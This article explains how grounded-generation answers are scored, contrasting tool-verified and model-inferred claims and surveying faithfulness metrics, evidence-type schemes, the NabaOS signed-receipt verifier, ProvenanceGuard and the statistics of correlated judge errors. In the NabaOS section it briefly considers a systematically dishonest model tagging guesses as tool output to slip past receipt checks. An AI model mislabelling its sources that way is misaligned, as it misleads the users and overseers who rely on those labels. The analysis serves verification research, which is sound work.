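# Tool-verified and model-inferred evidence in grounded generation, and how to weight them

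## What grounded generation is and what its two kinds of evidence are

In grounded generation, a language model writes an answer that is supposed to rest on evidence supplied with the question, such as company documents, search results or server readings. Without such evidence, the model has to answer from what it learned in training. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) describes two drawbacks of this: a model cannot answer questions about events after its training, and even the largest models struggle to memorise facts that appear rarely in the training text.

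Evidence usually reaches the model in one of two ways. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. Developers call this arrangement retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. In a tool call, the model outputs a structured request for an operation such as a database query or a web search. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the model never runs the operation itself; other software does, and the result goes back into the conversation. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) describes each such step as a tool name, its arguments, and its result. If the system saves that record, a reader can later compare the answer with it. The model's context is everything available to it while writing (instructions, question, retrieved passages, and tool results).

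The finished answer tends to mix tool-verified and model-inferred claims. *GSAR* (Kamelhar, 2026), which presents a method for scoring the reports of AI agents that investigate computer failures, contrasts a claim that a processor's utilisation exceeded 95% at a given time with a claim that this "likely caused the downstream latency spike". The first claim gives a figure returned by a monitoring tool, and it is tool-verified once someone has checked that it matches the tool's recorded output. A claim that matches a retrieved document is also called tool-verified. The second claim is model-inferred because the model concluded it from its context or trained knowledge, and no tool output or source states it. The report presents both claims in the same confident prose and doesn't show the engineer reading it which one can be looked up.

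### A five-claim incident report

Kamelhar works through a short illustrative report about a server called node X. It has five claims.

| | Claim | Origin | What the evidence holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CPU utilisation on node X reached 97% at 14:02 | Tool | A matching reading |
| 2 | The request rate dropped at the same moment | Tool | Matching data |
| 3 | A runaway background job is the likely cause | Model | No support |
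| 4 | A region-wide network event is also plausible | Model | No conflict, but no reading that shows such an event |
| 5 | The saturation was transient | Model | A log that shows saturation continuing through 14:17 |

Claims 1 and 2 are observations, although the second requires comparing two series of readings to find that the changes coincided. The third is a guess at a cause. Kamelhar classifies the fourth separately, as an alternative explanation that neither repeats nor conflicts with the others, but the model still inferred that a network event is "plausible".

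The fifth claim is unlike the others because the model inferred it, yet a tool's output is direct evidence against it. A model-inferred claim can therefore still be checked. The verdict also depends on what "transient" means. Some engineers might call fifteen minutes of saturation transient, but Kamelhar's label is based on the assumption that this is too long to count.

### Atomic claims and the judge

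Evaluators first split an answer into atomic claims, which are statements small enough to be supported or unsupported as a whole. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to do this. In an example from its instructions, one sentence about photosynthesis is split into four claims, one for each ingredient and one for the oxygen produced. Each claim must also make sense alone, so "She likes playing piano" becomes "Mary likes playing piano". When a small model, Llama 3B Instruct, answered 76 questions at length, this procedure produced 1,782 claims, or about 23 per answer.

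Splitting matters because a single sentence can hold both an observation and a conclusion. In "CPU reached 97% at 14:02, probably because of a runaway job", the CPU figure is a reading and the cause is a guess, so no single verdict fits the whole sentence. Kamelhar lists such compound claims among the limitations of GSAR. A splitter can also distort the claims it extracts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* that it should keep "X is true" separate from "X is likely true". If the splitter dropped "likely" from claim 3, a guess about node X would become a diagnosis.

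The next step is to decide whether each claim has support. People can do this, but it is slow, and most evaluators now use a judge, which is a language model that receives the evidence and the claims and returns verdicts. The same model often does the splitting. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Google, includes the prompts tried for its judges. One of them has the judge label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or, for greetings and opinions, in need of no evidence. "Supported" means that the context entails the sentence, so the sentence must be true if the context is. If the context contains only the facts that apples are red fruits and bananas are yellow fruits, "Bananas are green" is contradictory, while "Bananas are cheaper than apples" is unsupported because the context contains no prices. Jacovi and colleagues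 averaged the scores of three judge models because models tend to favour their own output.

### Faithful claims and true claims

None of these verdicts establishes whether a claim is true. Faithfulness, which many authors call groundedness, means that the evidence given to the system supports a claim. Factuality means that the claim is true, regardless of that evidence. A claim can have either property without the other.

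A claim can be faithful to its source and still be false, as a recent prank showed. Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* describes how the BBC reporter Thomas Germain published an article on a personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. The article put Germain first and cited a South Dakota contest that never took place. Within 24 hours, Google's AI summaries and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking. A judge checking an answer that named Germain as the champion against the article would have found no error, because the two agreed.

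An answer can also be true but unfaithful to its source. *FaithBench* (2024) includes a passage stating that water has a smell. A model that answers "water is odorless" is right about water but unfaithful to the passage. More often, the source doesn't cover the point and the model adds something true from memory. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), annotators used Wikipedia and Google Search to check one-sentence summaries with unsupported content. At most 7.8% of any one summariser's summaries were unfaithful but factual.

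The share can be far larger. In the answers that Fadeeva and colleagues collected from Llama 3B Instruct, 91.0% of claims were true but only 37.3% were faithful to the retrieved passages. Even if every faithful claim was true, more than half of all claims were true but unsupported by the passages. This was largely because the prompt asked the model to draw equally on the passages and its own knowledge, so the figure is not an estimate of how ordinary systems behave. It does show that answers can be mostly correct and still score low on faithfulness.

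Models also differ in which of the two they are good at. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) tested answering from a given document and answering from memory separately. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 62.1% with the document and 30.6% from memory, whereas OpenAI's o3 scored 36.2% and 57.1%. The two tests used different questions, so a model's two scores are not directly comparable, but Claude did better than o3 with the document and worse from memory.

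Much confusion over the word "hallucination" arises because people don't say which standard they are applying. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street but, when asked for his address, replies that Holmes is fictional and has none. A researcher who studies summaries would mark this as an error, while one who studies general knowledge would accept it. Liu and colleagues propose that researchers state, for every evaluation, the "world" against which they check claims. For a faithfulness score, that world is the supplied evidence.

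### The uniform score

The standard way to turn verdicts on claims into a number is to divide. Es and colleagues introduced it for RAG in 2023 as part of Ragas, a toolkit for evaluating such systems. A judge extracts the set of statements S from an answer and decides for each one whether the retrieved context supports it. With V as the set of supported statements, the score is

F = |V| / |S|

or the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. Ragas' *Faithfulness*, the toolkit's documentation page, still gives this formula. In its example the retrieved text describes Einstein as a German-born physicist born on 14 March 1879, and the answer places the birth in Germany on 20 March 1879. The country passes, the date fails, and the answer scores 0.5. This is uniform weighting: each claim counts for one, whatever kind of support it has.

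The score then depends on what "supported" means. Es and colleagues call an answer faithful if its claims "can be inferred from the context". This rule is sensible for catching invented claims, but it is broad. Both a sentence copied from a source and a conclusion two steps away from it meet this definition, and each adds one to the numerator.

Another example in the documentation shows how broad the rule is. The question is when the first Super Bowl took place, and the answer is 15 January 1967. The retrieved passage gives that date for the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and doesn't contain the words "Super Bowl". The answer is correct because both names refer to the same game, but that fact came from outside the passage. The answer still scores 1.0, the same as a verbatim quotation would.

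Es and colleagues tested their metric on questions drawn from 50 Wikipedia pages, and it agreed with human annotators 95% of the time about which of two answers was more faithful. But in each pair, ChatGPT had written one answer with access to the relevant text and the other without it, so a judge can pass this test without distinguishing whether a claim was read from the text or inferred.

FACTS Grounding has stricter rules. One of its prompts forbids the judge to use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", and an entire response fails if a single informative claim lacks grounding. The Super Bowl answer might fail under these rules. But stricter rules only change which claims pass, and a quotation and a valid deduction still get the same verdict. Kamelhar objects that earlier faithfulness measures give equal weight to a claim based on a value from a tool and a claim based on general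 knowledge once both count as supported. GSAR instead uses typed weighting, which gives each claim a weight from 0 to 1 depending on its evidence type, meaning the kind of support it has.

For agents that use tools, Khatchadourian gives the same fraction but lets evaluators choose the rule for deciding whether a claim is supported. They must specify how to extract claims, how much rounding to allow, whether several pieces of evidence can jointly support a claim, and how to treat unresolved claims. Two evaluators who choose different rules can give the same answer different scores while both reporting "faithfulness".

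### What the two labels cover

A claim is tool-verified if it matches what a tool or source returned, even if that output is wrong. If the sensor on node X were faulty, claim 1 would still match the recorded 97% reading. Germain's ranking also counts as tool-verified because it matched a retrieved page.

Even the matching takes some care. Khatchadourian gives the example of an output stating that an account exceeded a limit. Checking this requires the account's value, the limit that applied, and the units and timing of both. An output claiming the opposite could contain the same account and two numbers, so a check that looks only for shared figures would pass both outputs.

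Wording causes similar trouble. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for the revenue of a fictional company whose report put "total revenue" at $847.2 million. One repeated the figure, one quoted it with its surrounding words, and one rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth wrote "revenue" for "total revenue", which involves a small inference that the two are the same. Most people would still say that all four answers match the report.

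The label "model-inferred" is even broader. *GenProve* (2026), a method that trains models to cite their sources sentence by sentence, defines inference as stating a fact that the source implies but does not state. It separates inference from quotation and from compression, which is condensing what the source contains. This definition is workable for documents, but the model-inferred claims in an agent's report include at least three quite different kinds.

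Some inferred claims are strict deductions. If one tool returns a balance of 1,200 and another returns a limit of 1,000 in the same currency at the same time, the claim that the account is over its limit appears in neither output, yet it is as certain as the two numbers. Others are plausible guesses, like the runaway background job. In a milder example from Fadeeva and colleagues, most chestnuts ripen within a period of 10 to 30 days, according to a passage, and the model's output adds that this is the *best* time to harvest them. AlignScore, a model that rates how well a text supports a claim from 0 to 1, gave this claim 0.61. More than 40% of the claims they examined also had intermediate scores, between 0.1 and 0.9.

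The remainder is recalled knowledge, which the model brings from training and which may have no connection to the evidence. It is often mixed with deduction. Sarkar and colleagues give the example of inferring from "The cat sat on the mat" that an animal sat on the mat. This requires the premise that cats are animals, which the sentence does not supply. That premise is safe, and the one about the Super Bowl is nearly as safe, but an agent that assumes a certain error code always means a failed disk is also relying on an unstated premise, with much more at stake. Sarkar and colleagues warn that almost any inference can be described as relying on such a premise, which makes it hard to say where deduction from the evidence ends and recall begins.

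## How a claim gets its evidence type

To treat readings and guesses differently, an evaluator needs a list of evidence types and a way to assign one to each claim. No standard list exists, and the published ones group the same claims differently.

### Three lists of types

GSAR has eight evidence types. Kamelhar reserves *tool match* for claims that an evaluator can trace directly to a structured tool output, such as a log line or a database record. *Signal match* covers the fields of the alert that started the investigation, and *specific data* covers explicit numbers in the report. *Negative evidence* is for claims that something is missing, and *complementary finding* is for alternative explanations that conflict with nothing else. The remaining types are *synthesis*, *inference* and *domain*, which means general knowledge of the field.

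GSAR records a claim's type separately from the verdict on it. Claims 3 and 5 about node X are both inferences, but claim 3 only lacks support, while a log contradicts claim 5. The borders between types are less clear. Claim 1 (CPU at 97%) matches a tool's output and contains an explicit number, and Kamelhar labels it a tool match. Claim 2 (the request rate dropped at the same moment) is labeled specific data, although it contains no number. Two careful people could easily label these claims differently, but this would make little difference because the two types have almost the same weight.

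*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) presents NabaOS, a verification system for personal agents that handle tasks like email. Its six evidence types come from Nyāya, a school of Indian philosophy that classifies the ways people can come to know something. "Alice sent you 3 emails" is direct tool output, and "Alice seems worried about the deadline" is an inference. A statement that a search found no emails is a claim of absence, and a forecast credited to Reuters is outside testimony. The other two types are analogy and ungrounded (no evidence supports the claim).

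NabaOS checks each type of evidence differently, and some checks are much weaker than others. For direct tool output, it compares the claim with the recorded result. For an inference, it checks only that the premises exist. If an answer states that Alice seems stressed, NabaOS confirms that the tool returned emails from Alice, but it doesn't test whether those emails suggest stress. Claim 3 about node X would probably pass this check because the CPU readings exist, whereas Kamelhar counts it as unsupported. Readers therefore still have to judge the reasoning behind any claim that NabaOS labels an inference.

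Sarkar and colleagues propose labels that tell readers how a statement relates to its source: quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction, or deduction that depends on extra assumptions. If a report describes Acme's revenue growth and someone asks "Is Acme doing well?", no single passage contains the answer. The model has to decide what counts as doing well and which figures matter, and a reader might want to question both decisions. Sarkar and colleagues have not yet built or tested the scheme. They say that trained annotators must be able to tell the categories apart and that the distinctions must be useful to readers.

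The three lists correspond roughly as follows.

| What the claim rests on | GSAR | NabaOS | Support relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A statement in a tool output or source | Tool match, signal match, specific data | Direct tool output, outside testimony | Quotation, paraphrase |
| An empty search result | Negative evidence | Absence | No separate relation |
| A conclusion from the evidence | Inference, synthesis | Inference, analogy | Deduction, induction |
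| A conclusion that needs an unstated premise | Inference or domain | Inference or ungrounded | Deduction with extra assumptions |
| Nothing in the supplied evidence | Domain | Ungrounded | Outside the scheme |

Only Sarkar and colleagues separate a strict deduction from one that relies on an unstated premise. In the other two schemes, the claim that an account is over its limit and the guess about a runaway job can both count as "inference".

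Research on documents mostly uses a shorter list. *TROVE* (2025), a benchmark for tracing sentences to their sources, uses quotation, compression, inference and a category for other cases, such as contradiction. *GenProve* uses the first three. *VisProve* (2026) applies the same three labels to figures and tables in scientific papers and counts any comparison or calculation as inference. By that rule, claim 2 is an inference because it compares two series of readings, although Kamelhar treats it as data. The share of an answer that counts as "inferred" therefore depends partly on which list the evaluator uses.

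### When a judge assigns the label

In GSAR, a judge reads the report alongside all the raw evidence and gives each claim a type and references to the supporting outputs. This works with any agent whose evidence is saved, but the type depends on how the judge interprets the text.

Kamelhar describes two errors of this kind. In production, judges tended to label real observations taken from an alert as inferences when the alert's origin was unclear. The other error appeared in a test with summaries that deliberately contained unsupported statements. GPT-5.4 often classified "the passages do not mention X" as grounded negative evidence and scored the summaries well, while Claude Opus 4.7 marked the same summaries down for the invented statements they also contained. Any passage omits almost everything, so true statements of absence are easy to produce, and a judge that credits them freely can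 give a high score to an answer that contains little information.

Some models are also worse at working out where information came from. In *LaunderBench* (2026), twelve models had to label every source in a chain of reports that started with a first-hand witness. One version presented the chain as shuffled sentences, so the model had to work out who had told whom, and another listed the links directly. Success depended on how capable the model was. The paper warns that a model can be cheap and obedient "without being qualified to make the provenance decision itself", which matters because evaluators often choose small judges to save money.

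Even a capable judge model may change its verdict when its instructions are reworded. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3 Opus write four paraphrases of each of several established judge prompts, and had people confirm that the versions described the same task. They then measured how consistently five judge models rated across all five wordings, using Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

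When the wording stayed fixed, repeated runs agreed at 0.89. When judges rated groundedness from 1 to 5 under five different wordings, agreement averaged 0.69, ranging from 0.55 for GPT-4o to 0.90 for Kimi-K2.5. Groundedness was the most stable of the eight qualities tested, which averaged 0.40 overall. Human annotators who worked from the different wordings reached 0.80. The judges were older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, so current ones may be more consistent. But these judges only had to place an answer on one scale, and wording can affect the result more when a judge must choose among eight overlapping evidence types.

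One remedy is to run several wordings and keep a verdict only if more than half of them agree. On three datasets with human ratings, these verdicts correlated with people's at 0.55 to 0.63, compared with 0.54 to 0.55 for a plain average of the five wordings. But on tasks with more than two possible ratings, about 41% of cases had no majority. Part of the gain may come from leaving those cases out, since the correlation was 0.51 to 0.61 when Subasic and colleagues used the average for them instead.

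### When the model labels its own claims

The model that writes the answer could also supply the labels, since it has the evidence in its context and can attach a source to each sentence as it writes. *TRACER* (2026) requires a tool-using agent to give, for every sentence, the ID of a tool call, a passage copied exactly from that call's output, and a relation such as quotation, compression or inference. For an inference, the passage must include the key facts behind it, such as the years or numbers in a calculation.

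Ordinary software can verify that the tool call exists and that the copied passage appears in its output, character by character. It can't as easily verify how the passage relates to the sentence, or whether it supports the sentence at all. Nothing in the way a model writes forces its answer to follow from the quotation next to it. In *Reading Is Not Leaking* (2026), four language models answered questions from firms' public records and had to support their answers with exact quotations. Depending on the model, 1% to 30% of the cited answers included a quotation that wasn't verbatim. Among the answers whose quotations were all verbatim, only 49% to 73% were correct.

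*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) argues that a system should require source labels to be structured metadata that other software can check independently, because a model can fabricate a label written as text. For an agent, the natural source of this metadata is the execution log, which records the tool calls that actually ran.

### Signed receipts in NabaOS

NabaOS combines the log with the model's own tags. Suppose a user asks an agent to check for messages from Alice. The process runs as follows:

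1. The model requests an email search. The runtime, which is the software surrounding the model, performs it.
2. The runtime writes a receipt with an ID, the tool's name, the time and duration, and the number of results, in this case 3. It also extracts key facts from the output, such as the sender and subject.
3. It adds a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes if the data changes.
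4. It signs the receipt with an HMAC, a code computed from the receipt and a secret key. The model never sees the key, so it can't produce a valid receipt for a search that didn't happen.
5. The model receives the user's request, the raw search output and the receipt's ID, along with an instruction to tag its claims. It writes an answer and gives each factual claim a type and the ID of the receipt that supports it.
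6. A verification engine looks up each receipt, checks its signature, and applies the check for that type. "You have 5 emails from Alice" fails because the receipt records 3. "No emails were found" fails because the count isn't zero. A receipt ID that doesn't exist exposes an invented tool call.
7. The user sees the answer with trust levels attached: fully verified, mostly verified, partial, unreliable or ungrounded.

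The comparison in step 6 needs no judge, and the whole verification adds less than 15 milliseconds to a response. But it checks only the extracted facts. Whoever connects a tool to NabaOS decides in advance which fields count as facts, so a subtly misleading paraphrase of an email's text can pass verification.

Basu writes that changing the result count would invalidate the signature, but the signed string printed in the paper contains only the ID, the tool's name, the two hashes and the time. It omits the count and the extracted facts, the fields that the engine compares with the answer. The model can't exploit this because it can't reach the stored receipts, but someone with access to the storage could alter a count without invalidating the signature. Recomputing the count from the original output, whose hash is signed, would reveal the change.

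The division between direct output and inference still relies on the model's tags. About 92% of Claude's responses included them, compared with 88% of GPT-4's and 85% of those from open-weight models. NabaOS treats a response without tags as entirely ungrounded. It can still catch invented calls, wrong counts and false claims of absence there, because those checks need only the receipts. But if a model tags a guess as tool output, NabaOS can only make a rough comparison between the claim and the recorded facts.

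When an agent browses the web on its own, the runtime has no receipts for the steps in between, so NabaOS fetches the cited pages again, repeats calculations, checks dates for consistency, and compares important claims with independent sources. This takes 200 to 500 milliseconds and can fail if a page has changed or blocks the request.

A log is also only useful if it is complete. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) describes a research assistant that searches a group's own collection of papers. A judge assessed how well the assistant's answers were supported by the passages it had retrieved, and did the same for a simpler retrieval system. At first there was no difference between the two, on two models and over three runs. But the log had omitted the passages from two of the assistant's reading tools, so the judge marked claims based on those passages as unsupported. With complete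 logs, the assistant's answers were about twice as well supported. Repeating the experiment had not exposed the mistake because every run had the same omission.

### How well NabaOS detects errors

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Mandarin and Spanish. Of these, 600 were clean and 1,200 contained a deliberately inserted error, 200 for each of six error types. For comparison, Basu ran a classifier that checks the response for signs of error, such as the density of its claims and the uncertainty of its wording.

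| Inserted error | Found by NabaOS | Found by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Invented tool call | 94.2% | 65% |
| "Nothing found" when the tool had returned results | 91.3% | 60% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% | 68% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% | 71% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% | 72% |
| Invented source | 78.4% | 58% |

Receipts help most when they are enough on their own to check a claim. NabaOS beats the classifier by about 29 points on invented tool calls and 31 on false claims of absence, but by only 10 on inferences presented as fact. That last gap is the smallest in the table, yet this error matters most when separating tool-verified from model-inferred claims. An execution log can prove that a search ran and returned three emails, but it doesn't record what the model concluded from them.

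In the headline result, NabaOS found 91% of errors and raised false alarms on 4% of clean scenarios. The 91% doesn't match the table, where the six error types have equal numbers of scenarios and their rates average about 87%. The rates Basu gives for the four languages average about 91%, but they cover the same 1,200 scenarios, so the two averages should match. The percentages also can't be simple counts from a single run, because with 200 scenarios per type, each rate would be a multiple of half a percentage point. The ordering of the error types is plausible given how the checks work, but the exact figures deserve some caution.

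Basu also measured how often claims at each trust level were correct, finding 98.7% for fully verified claims, 94.2% for mostly verified, 82.5% for partial, 71.2% for ungrounded and 23.4% for unreliable. Most of the errors among fully verified claims came from tools that had returned wrong data, which the receipts recorded accurately. The large difference between ungrounded and unreliable claims makes sense, because unreliable claims tend to conflict with a receipt, whereas ungrounded claims have no receipt, and much of what a model recalls from training is true. Basu interprets the 71.2% as the accuracy of recalled knowledge. But the ungrounded category also includes responses without tags, so the figure may also reflect untagged claims that came from tools.

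Basu's test probably favours NabaOS. Basu inserted the errors into otherwise correct answers, and most of the six error types match a check that the system performs. Real errors may be less tidy, for example when a model merges two emails into one or reports a correct count for the wrong week. Basu acknowledges that real errors may differ in frequency and subtlety, and that a systematically dishonest model could tag every claim as tool output. The receipts would still expose that model's invented calls and wrong counts, but inferences tagged as tool output would be much harder to find.

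### Finding the source of each claim

A label like "direct tool output" is incomplete unless it records which output. Alvarez, Rajan and colleagues (2026), in *ProvenanceGuard*, give the example of a medical agent that cites a patient's chart for the finding that the drug empagliflozin reduced deaths. A published trial supports the finding, but the chart doesn't contain it. A judge that checks the claim against all the pooled evidence would mark it as supported and miss the false attribution.

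ProvenanceGuard keeps each tool output separate, with its own source ID, and routes every atomic claim to one source. It first converts the claim and each chunk of evidence into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then averages the embeddings of all the chunks from a source s:

r_s = (1/n_s) × (e_s,1 + e_s,2 + … + e_s,n_s)

Here n_s is the number of chunks and e_s,i is the embedding of chunk i. If q is the claim's embedding, the program chooses the source with the highest value of

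cos(q, r_s)

which measures how closely the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. In effect, the claim goes to the source whose overall subject matter is most like its own.

A small language model then classifies text from the chosen source as entailing the claim, contradicting it, or doing neither. Separate checks look for the claim's exact values, such as doses and dates. A classifier combines these signals into a probability that the source supports the claim, and the claim passes if the probability is at least 0.65. Finally, the program compares the chosen source with the one the answer names. If the answer names none, the program defaults to patient records for statements about the patient and to the literature for general medical statements. If any claim fails, the program blocks the whole answer.

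Alvarez and colleagues tested ProvenanceGuard on 361 claims from 40 recorded runs of a medical agent. Two prompts on a small Gemma 4 model produced the first labels, and human experts reviewed them. ProvenanceGuard blocked nearly all the bad claims, with a recall of 0.993. It also blocked 67 of the 222 good ones, so its precision, the share of blocked claims that were bad, was only 0.673. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.802. MiniCheck, an existing checker that ignores source identity, had an F1 score of 0.783, but with only 40 runs this difference is not statistically significant.

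ProvenanceGuard's main addition is the source label. It chose the right source for 85.8% of the 260 claims that had one. This result is modest because each of those claims had at most two candidate sources. Accuracy fell to 68.1% when the program also had to identify how the source related to the claim, such as supporting or contradicting it.

A harder set had about ten candidates per claim, many of them on the same topic. Blocking still worked, with an F1 of 0.846, but the program chose the right source only 50.3% of the time and got both source and relation right for 22.9% of claims. That last figure was 12.7% where the wrong candidate was a similar chart or another patient's record. This weakness is predictable when routing by subject matter, because the records of two patients with the same disease have similar embeddings. GPT-5.4 produced the labels for this set, so some of the apparent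 errors may be mistakes in the labels.

In a separate test, the program caught all 50 answers in which Alvarez and colleagues had deliberately swapped a chart for the literature or the reverse. Those swaps were explicit and the two kinds of source are easy to distinguish, so the result doesn't contradict the low scores on the harder set. The program can also send a blocked answer for repair and check it again. In one run, all 173 blocked answers passed after repair, but in 144 of them the repair replaced the remaining unverified content with a cautious statement that made no factual claim.

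### Sentences and conclusions that do not fit one label

All these methods are easiest to apply when a claim has one type and one source, but many sentences mix types or sources. The earlier sentence combining a CPU reading with a guessed cause needs two labels. A system that assigns one type per sentence will either underrate the reading or overrate the guess. *TROVE* and *GenProve* allow several labels per sentence, so this one could get a quotation label for the CPU log and an inference label for some other entry. But each label applies to the link between the sentence and a source, so the reader can't tell from the labels which words are quoted and which are inferred.

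The usual solution is to split the sentence first, but splitting introduces errors. Alvarez and colleagues compared their rule-based splitter's output with an independently extracted set of 263 claims. The splitter produced 382 claims and recovered 93.5% of the reference set, so it rarely missed a claim but often split too finely. Among the matched claims that contained exact values, such as numbers or dates, it preserved those values exactly in only 56.3%. Losing exact values is a serious problem for tool-verified claims, because the evaluator usually wants to check the number.

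The opposite problem arises when one claim needs two passages, as with the account that is over its limit. Fischer and colleagues used a judge that compares each claim with one passage at a time, so it did not count such claims as supported. With complete logs, it found support for 62.7% of claims in the average answer from one version of their assistant and 54.0% from another. They describe these figures as minimums because their assistant often combines several papers in an answer.

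They also suggest that the unsupported claims are typically such combinations, not inventions. Their evidence is that when asked 100 questions about papers that don't exist, the assistant never cited a paper from the local collection. That shows restraint with citations, but not that the unsupported claims were true or that two passages together would support them. To find out, someone would have to compare a sample of those claims with all the retrieved passages.

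ProvenanceGuard has a similar limitation because it routes each claim to a single source and tests it only against text from that source. One solution would be to check every pair of passages, but the assistant in *MuninAI* retrieved 26 to 38 passages per answer, and 30 passages make 435 pairs. GSAR's judge can process all the evidence together and list several references for one claim, so it can credit support that comes from several passages combined. The result then depends again on one model's interpretation of the text, which can change with the wording of its instructions.

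## Why a check and an inference differ as evidence

A tool's reading is evidence for a claim to the extent that the tool returns it more often when the claim is true than when it is false. The same test applies to a model's statement.

### The likelihood ratio

Statisticians express this comparison as a likelihood ratio. For a piece of evidence E and a claim H, it is

LR = P(E if H is true) / P(E if H is false)

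For a positive medical test, *Likelihood ratios*, a guide for clinicians, defines it as the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way, so it should change nobody's mind. The ratio doesn't depend on how common the disease is, which lets a doctor combine it with any prior belief. The rule for doing so, as Arbital's *Bayes' rule* gives it, uses odds:

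odds after = odds before × LR

Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25) that a service on node X restarted at 14:05. The engineer might check the restart log or have only a model's statement that the service restarted. The rates below are invented.

| Evidence | How often it appears if the service restarted | How often it appears if it did not | LR | Odds after | Probability after |
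|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 98% | 1% | 98 | 24.5 | 96% |
| Model's statement | 90% | 45% | 2 | 0.5 | 33% |

The two hit rates are close, so almost all of the difference comes from false positives, because a restart is plausible in an incident report whether or not one happened.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes the strengths easier to compare. In base 2, the model's statement adds 1 to the logarithm of the odds, and the log entry adds about 6.6. Seven statements of the same quality would therefore outweigh the log entry, but only if they were independent.

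### Why a second opinion adds little

Two opinions about a claim are independent if, once you know whether the claim is true, learning one tells you nothing more about the other. Answers from the same model, or from models with similar training, rarely meet this condition because they tend to contain the same plausible falsehoods.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two checkers accept the same false claim:

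FA = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each checker accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The product p₁p₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from shared errors.

Suppose a second model, with the same 90% and 45% rates, also states that the service restarted. If the two models' errors are independent, both accept a false restart 0.45 × 0.45 = 20% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept it 30% of the time. For true restarts, the table uses the same formula and assumes the same correlation.

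| Correlation | LR of both statements together | Probability of a restart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 2.8 | 41% |
| 0.8 | 2.2 | 36% |
| 1 | 2.0 | 33% |

At a correlation of 1, the second model adds no evidence, so the probability stays at the 33% that one statement gave. A correlation of 0.4 is realistic, since *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average of 0.39 among nine judge models. The log's errors have other causes, such as a wrong clock or a lost entry. If the log's errors are independent of the model's, a log entry raises the odds from 0.5 to 49, which is a probability of 98%.

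Shared errors are also hard to notice, because people usually investigate when checkers disagree. Gorbett and colleagues consider two checkers that accept 10% and 5% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim only 0.5% of the time, so disagreement with the weaker checker exposes 90% of the stronger one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.4, both accept 3.1% of false claims, and disagreement exposes only 38% of the stronger checker's errors. In the worst case, the weaker checker accepts every false claim the stronger one does, so disagreement exposes none of the stronger checker's errors.

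Choosing a very different model doesn't necessarily help. If we replace the 5% checker with one that accepts 20% of false claims, but whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with the other checker's, the two will accept the same 3.2% of false claims, slightly more than before. Better models may not be more independent either, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models share more of their errors.

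Evaluators can catch some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues give each checker a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A checker that accepts both must be wrong about one. In their illustration, two checkers both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs. In six of those pairs, they also accept the true statement, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, they reject the true statement, and evaluators need a source outside both models to distinguish the shared error from agreement on the truth.

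### New observations and new conclusions

Models that reason differently can still make the same mistake if they read the same evidence. Dietrich and List make this point about juries in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*. In the classical model, a majority of competent, independent jurors becomes almost certain to be right as the jury grows. But real jurors all hear the same evidence, and their votes depend on that evidence rather than directly on what happened, so adding jurors doesn't correct for misleading evidence.

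Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, apply a general version of this idea, the data processing inequality, to language models. Let Y be the correct answer, C the context, and M a message that an agent writes from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The reasoning is simple. Anyone who has C could produce M from it and then use M however its reader would, so the best possible guess from C is at least as good as the best guess from M. Tran and Kiela use the result to compare single agents with teams that pass messages. It applies equally to a claim that a model infers from its context, since that claim is also a product of the context.

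C has to include everything the model used, both the supplied text and its trained knowledge. An engineer who has only a log excerpt can learn from the model what an error code means. But the model's training data contains no reading from node X at 14:02 today. Only a new observation, such as one from a tool call, can supply that. *PACE* (2026) lists external tools among the ways a team of agents can overcome the limit.

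The inequality also describes the best possible use of a context, whereas real models overlook things, especially in long texts. Tran and Kiela show that a second pass can recover information the first pass missed, though never more than the context held. So the engineer may catch a misread number by asking the same model again, but can't find out this way whether the number in the context was right.

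Mathematicians learn a great deal by deduction, yet on the same measure even a flawless deduction adds nothing, because its premises already settle the conclusion. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, attribute this apparent conflict to an assumption in information theory that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer would see every consequence of its evidence at once.

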